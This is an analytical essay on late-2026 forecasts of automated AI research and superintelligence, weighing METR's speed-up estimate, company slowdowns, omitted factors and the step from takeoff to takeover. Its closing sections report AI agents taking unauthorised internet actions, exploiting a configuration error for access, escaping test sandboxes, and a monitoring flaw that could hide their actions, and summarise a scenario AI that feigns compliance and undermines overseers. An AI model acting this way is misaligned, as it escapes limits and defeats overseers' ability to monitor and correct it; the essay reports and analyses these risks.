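The method based on the capabilities index starts from the observation that each extra point must have added more uplift than the one before. If that effect keeps growing linearly and the staff reports are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI instead gave no meaningful help a year ago, SAR arrives earlier, in July, because all of the speed-up must then have happened in the past twelve months.

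Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if software progress can keep accelerating without new chips. Since SAR comes before superintelligence, the forecasters infer a date in 2027. The evidence on r, the returns to research, doesn't settle whether software progress can keep accelerating this way. Someone who gives it a 50% chance can use the toy model for only half of their forecast.

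These methods give fairly similar dates, but they mostly extrapolate from the same year of progress at Anthropic. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals that year, or benefited from a one-off jump, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

### Learning from a surprise, or trusting a failed model?

Keeping the runs that fit new evidence is a standard way to learn from it. The forecasters had always said that they were guessing many of the parameters, and they included runs with higher values to represent the chance that their guesses were too low. Those runs should count for more when the evidence favours them.

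But filtering can only choose among runs of the same equations. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, which gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and 10% confident in an alternative that gave it a 30% chance. After the speed-up is observed, the odds in favour of the model are 0.9 × 0.04 to 0.1 × 0.3, or 36 to 30. Confidence in the model should therefore fall to about 55%, and the alternative, which the filtered median of February 2027 leaves out, should supply nearly half of the new forecast.

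A match with the single figure of 1.7 doesn't distinguish between two alternative explanations that differ greatly on when SAR could arrive. Coding help may speed up research more than the equations allow, for instance because easier coding lets researchers try many more small experiments. Progress could then be 1.7 times as fast with AI that is much less advanced than the AI in the surviving runs, and SAR could be years away. Or AI may improve at research faster than any of the forecasters had assumed, in which case SAR could come as soon as the filtered model predicts.

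METR's estimate is also subject to measurement error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the August model had put 80% of its probability near a true speed-up of 1.2, 16% near 1.4 and 4% at 1.7 or more. Suppose also that METR's methods would produce an estimate of 1.7 three times as often if the truth were 1.4 as if it were 1.2, and five times as often if it were 1.7 or more. Such an estimate would then raise the chance that the truth is 1.7 or more from 4% to only about 14%, so someone who trusted the August model shouldn't treat a noisy estimate as exact. Someone who puts the chance much higher must have already doubted the model or consider METR's estimate very reliable.

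Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error in both the parameters and the equations. One leading candidate concerns coding by AI near the AC level. They describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. This is a good reason to give the filtered runs limited weight, since the forecasters are using a model to predict the next few months without knowing why it was wrong about the last three.

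They all now think SAR will probably arrive at some point in 2027, though they didn't simply adopt the model's February date. They give a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts are better supported than the February date because they also draw on the simpler extrapolations. Direct evidence about the AI's research taste would strengthen them further. The surviving runs imply that AI already has the taste of a median researcher, while METR's view, as McCandlish summarised it, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both could be true, since the median researcher doesn't make those contributions either. A good test of taste would be a better check on the filtered model than another point on the benchmark line.

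### Too much or too late?

Sceptics had reasons to doubt an acceleration before METR's report. In May, Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not far above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure than the time horizon that had caused alarm. He also attributed much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters. Naam's data on tasks at OpenAI also support the sceptics, since agents there were still unreliable even on short jobs. METR's internal scores weaken Marcus's first objection, at least for Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about reliability, because progress on well-specified tasks can double while people still have to check most of the work.

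Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite complaint. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but argues that people should have made most of the change months earlier. He says Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace in public, and asks what anyone had expected a report from inside Anthropic to show. He also warns against overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

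Some of the evidence was available before the August forecast. In July, METR published an estimate by Thomas Kwa, who started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, so Kwa's minimum didn't imply 1.7.

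More information became public between August and November. According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and the figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 followed. Both figures describe the total acceleration rather than AI's contribution, but a forecaster who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI less than a 4% chance should already have raised that estimate in response. The complaint is therefore fairer about the autumn than about August. The scores of the newest internal models, which made a one-off step less plausible, weren't public until METR described them.

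Many other forecasters were also surprised. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. These reactions show that the result was unexpected, but they don't independently confirm it, since they all respond to the same report.

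The next few months should test the forecasts better than any of the earlier revisions did. Suppose progress goes from 1.2 times its historical rate in May to 1.7 times in November. If AI's contribution then grows by the same factor over the next six months, progress will be about 3.5 times its historical rate by May 2027. A rate still near 2 would be strong evidence against the filtered model. However, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies act on that, 2027 could pass without a SAR, and we wouldn't learn whether the forecast would otherwise have been right.

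## What do the models leave out?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down AI development, but OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer, after AI agents it was testing took unauthorised action on the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then paused some of its training too.

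In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had barred internet access by then.

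At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's pause was over but Anthropic had begun a new delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company won't start pretraining its next model until at least January, instead of in November as planned. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, though it announced two others, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

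A six-week delay can't change a forecast much, especially if research continues during it. Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more later. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more capable successors. Amodei's proposals for legislation include an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations of AI a company could produce in a year if it had to put each one to work before starting on the next.

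| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 |

The wait hardly matters at today's pace, but it would slow a rapid takeoff a lot. It sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument is enough to rule out a singularity. The table somewhat overstates the effect, because the company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait.

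### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast of AI progress can change AI progress, because the people who make decisions about AI may read it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues argued that if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow down. If companies believed the 2027 forecast and slowed down in response, they would make it wrong.

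Forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling. Investors who expect superintelligence soon may pay for more data centres, and a government that expects a rival to build it first may speed up its own development.

There is little evidence of either effect so far. Vance may have read the scenario without changing any decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the speed of AI progress since about the summer as one reason to slow down, but he was reacting more to what he had seen than to anyone's forecast.

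In principle, a forecaster can account for how companies and governments will react to the forecast. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if companies continue at full speed and no chance if they slow down. Suppose also that every 10 points of probability in the forecast make a slowdown 8 points more likely. A forecast of 60% then makes the chance of a slowdown 48%, so the true chance of SAR falls to 31%. A forecast of about 41% makes the chance of a slowdown about 32%, which leaves a true chance of about 41%, so the forecast stays correct after publication. But nobody knows how strongly companies and governments would react, so it's simpler to forecast what would happen without a slowdown.

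A forecast like that is hard to score once its condition fails. If companies slow down and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters can blame the slowdown and sceptics can say that SAR was never close. It may also be unclear whether the condition has failed. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers a six-week slowdown substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By his standard, the condition has already failed, even though six weeks makes little difference to a forecast for the whole of 2027.

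Scoring only the cases where nobody slows down would also be misleading, because companies are more likely to slow down when AI is advancing quickly. Imagine 100 possible futures, with AI advancing fast in 50 of them. At full speed, SAR would arrive in 2027 in 45 of the fast futures and 5 of the others, so the correct full-speed forecast is 50%. Now suppose companies slow down in 40 of the fast futures and 10 of the others. That leaves 10 fast futures and 40 others without a slowdown. At the same rates as before, SAR arrives in 2027 in 9 of those fast futures and 4 of the others, or 26% of the 50. A forecaster who said 50% would look overconfident even though the full-speed forecast was correct.

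### Data, chips and money

AI progress also depends on training data, which the AI Futures Model doesn't track separately. The model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Lifland wrote that data could hold progress back more or less than this assumption implies. He guessed that including data would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if companies can't fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) data.

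Kokotajlo thought two related limitations of current AI were especially plausible obstacles: it needs far more data than people do to learn something, and it has trouble learning on the job. But he wasn't sure companies have to overcome either before AI can greatly speed up research. An AI that learns slowly from each example might compensate by learning from every copy that customers are using.

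Leaving out AI that designs and manufactures chips makes the model's takeoffs too slow. Factories take time to build, so this omission matters more over several years than over a few months. Lifland therefore made a large upward adjustment only to the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder (AC), and raised the one-year chance from 26% to 30%. He expected undiscovered mistakes in the model to make takeoff slower on balance, but thought the known omissions outweighed them. The group also thinks its model gives too little probability to takeoffs of under ten years, because a simulated company whose software progress stalls has to wait for chips that AI might have helped produce sooner.

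Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* do include research on hardware, but they may still get its speed wrong. One commenter on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* agreed with the review that Davidson's model neglects the supply chain in Taiwan. The commenter also expected new technologies such as advanced robots to create shortages of things that had never been scarce. Supply chain constraints and new shortages would both slow takeoff.

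Whether investment and electricity would make the forecast dates earlier or later is less clear. The AI Futures Model's forecast of computing power allows for limits on both, but it is fixed, so it doesn't change if very profitable AI attracts more money for chips and power stations, or if a financial crash reduces that money. Including these effects would probably widen the range of dates more than it would shift the median.

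Lifland also expects AI companies to change what kind of research they do. With a huge supply of AI labour, they could move to research that needs less compute. This would speed up takeoff, but the model doesn't allow for it. Suppose the output of a company's current research is proportional to labour^0.55, while another kind of research is only half as productive today but has output proportional to labour^0.8. If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, the current research would produce about 13 times as much as it does now. The other kind would produce about 20 times as much as the current research does now, so the company should switch. Data from past research can't show how large this effect would be, because companies had little reason to pursue the second kind while labour was scarce.

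### A world with one company

The AI Futures Model represents a single company and leaves out rivals that could copy it, steal from it or pressure it to move faster. Kokotajlo doesn't expect any real company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

Rivals matter most for estimating the effect of a slowdown. Suppose the leader pauses for six months and the next company is three months behind. If the second company carries on, the pause delays the first SAR by only three months. A model of the leader alone would predict a six-month delay. Mathur gives the usual gap between American and Chinese models as six to twelve months, so a pause by every American company might also delay the first SAR by less than the length of the pause.

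Theft would shrink that gap. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a SAR in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model. The theft wouldn't directly make the first SAR arrive earlier, but it would let a second country continue from there. Fear of being overtaken could then make both countries speed up.

Security measures can also slow progress by making it harder for researchers to use outside tools and share ideas. Anthropic is moving sensitive work onto highly restricted computers, and OpenAI now trains its best models without internet access. Companies have long benefited from methods discovered elsewhere, and the past growth rates that modellers extrapolate include that benefit. If companies become more secretive, the extrapolated rates will be too high.

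### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Model's equations describe AI research, so predicting when AI will outperform experts in law, medicine or management takes a further step, which the modellers call "very rough". To count as TED-AI, an AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs using half of the United States' AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do them all at once. Neither the time horizon nor research taste directly measures how close an AI is to meeting this test.

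One argument for a short gap is that AI capable of doing AI research will find ways to give AI whatever other skills it lacks. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in 2024, writing that automated researchers could solve all the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). He allowed that robotics might take longer and that laws or social choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

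The argument is stronger for some skills than for others. An AI can generate programming exercises and check its own answers, but learning how to run a hospital may require records that hospitals won't share, or years of seeing how decisions turn out. Automated researchers could invent methods that need less experience, but the model contains no information about how hard that would be. If it is very hard, TED-AI and superintelligence will arrive later than the model predicts, though the forecasts for AC and SAR could still be right.

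### From takeoff to takeover

When Lifland's forecast changed in November, he said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes the confused replies, including one from an OpenAI employee who noted that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others use them to mean something much milder. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until AI does all AI research, the time until people can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AIs are visibly in charge.

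A takeoff model can help with only the first of these. Concluding that a takeover will follow requires further premises about what the AI wants, who notices and who can stop it. The table shows where these premises appear in *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 is one of OpenBrain's AIs.

| Extra premise | Where it enters the story |
|---|---|
| The AI's aims conflict with people's | OpenBrain tries to train its AIs to share human values, but each generation is harder to supervise, and Agent-4 turns out hostile |
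| People don't recognise this in time | Agent-4 pretends to comply |
| The AI has enough access and authority | AIs do most of OpenBrain's work, under a shrinking number of human managers |
| Oversight fails | Agent-4 quietly undermines its overseers and prepares to shape the aims of its successor |
| Nobody stops it afterwards | In one ending, AIs effectively run everything by 2030 |

None of these developments follows from the scenario's milestone dates. Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance that a SAR arrives in 2027. The first sees a 50% chance that it has hostile aims, a 50% chance that it then escapes oversight, and a 50% chance that nobody then stops it. This person's estimate for a takeover by a SAR that arrives that year is 7.5%. The second puts each of those three probabilities at 90% and gets 44%.

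The speed of takeoff can still affect these probabilities. If AI improves tenfold between two safety tests, its overseers have less chance to notice a problem while they can still fix it. But a slow takeoff could end in a takeover if people never found a reliable way to check their AIs' goals. People could also hand over authority willingly, which wouldn't be a takeover. Lotz cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, an idea Amodei rejects.

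Researchers can study the extra premises directly, and a test and a review from 2026 provide some evidence about oversight. When OpenAI asked teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it had found no trivial way for agents to do this while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed this, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. The results show that oversight had serious gaps, but not that any AI wanted to take over, and they wouldn't change any input to a takeoff model.

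Much of the disagreement about takeover is therefore between people who agree that AI is advancing very quickly. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies aren't on track to make a SAR share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has warned of a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants to slow down but thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train their AIs, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He believes the risks can be very small if companies make the right choices.
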